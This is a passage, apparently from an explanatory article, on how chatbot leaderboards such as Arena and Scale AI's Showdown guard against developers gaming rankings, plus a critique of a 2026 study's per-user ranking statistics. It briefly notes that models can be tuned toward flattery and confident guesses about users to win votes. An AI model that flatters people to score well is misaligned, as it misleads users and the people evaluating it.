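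Arena's rules now deal with the first of these better than the second. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena still lets companies test several unreleased versions under code names and gives them the results and conversation data. But it marks scores from these tests as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release, and the new votes should remove the part of the score that was due to luck. If Arena lists a model before general release, the company must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. These rules would probably have caught the Llama 4 case, but they don't stop a company from releasing the version that voters like best.

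The policy also allows the company to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Asking for detailed answers in this prompt might win votes, as it did with AlpacaEval's judge, and is much cheaper than retraining the model.

Style control uses a regression to discount extra length and extra lists, which gives developers less reason to pad answers. They can still tune anything the regression doesn't measure, which on the default leaderboard seems to include tone, flattery and confident guesses about the user.

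Restricting data is another defence. Arena limits how many votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, so a model gains less from having practised on those prompts. This filter removes around 10% of all votes. Scale AI promises not to give outsiders the votes behind its Showdown rankings, or similar data less than 60 days old. This makes it harder to tune a model to Showdown's voters, but also harder for outsiders to check Scale AI's corrections, whereas anyone can rerun Arena's method on the votes it has released.

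### One ranking for many people

Even a leaderboard that nobody manipulates averages the votes of people who want different things. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried to measure how much this matters. They started with a 2023 collection of Chatbot Arena votes by 13,383 people and selected the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. They then ranked the models separately for each person and compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes.

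The personal rankings differed greatly from the overall one. With Bradley–Terry scores, the rank correlation between personal and overall rankings averaged 0.04 and was below 0.1 for 57% of users. With Elo ratings, it averaged 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that aggregate benchmarks do not reflect most people's preferences, and suggest that the Bradley–Terry method is more sensitive to individual taste.

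That conclusion is too strong for the data. The average user sent about 59 prompts, and there were 20 models, so each model appeared about six times in that person's votes. A win rate based on six comparisons has a margin of error of about 40 percentage points, so the personal rankings would look very different from the overall one even if all 115 people had the same taste.

The gap between the two methods also points to noise. Both used the same votes, so a correlation of 0.43 under one method means that the votes partly agree with the overall ranking, and the 0.04 under the other can't simply reflect what people prefer. Bradley–Terry fits are unreliable with so little data. If a model wins both of its only two comparisons, its estimated strength is infinite unless the fit has some rule to prevent this. Elo ratings start every model at the same score, and each vote in this study moved a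 rating by at most 32 points, so a lucky win had less effect.

A simple test could show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in taste. One could repeatedly draw 59 votes at random from the whole site, treat each draw as one user, and compute a ranking from it. If these simulated users matched the overall ranking much better than the real ones did, people's tastes would have to differ a good deal. If they matched it no better, small samples would explain most of the disagreement.

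Voters' tastes probably differ to some extent, including about length. Suppose half of Arena's voters don't care about length, and the other half have a length coefficient of 0.5. When equally strong models write 600 and 200 tokens, as in the earlier example, the first group chooses the longer answer 50% of the time and the second group 73% of the time. Together they choose it about 62% of the time, which is what the single coefficient of 0.249 predicts. Correcting with that coefficient would penalise long answers in the first group's votes, which never favoured them, and remove only about half of the effect in the second group's. A length coefficient for each person would avoid this, but 59 votes are far too few to estimate one.
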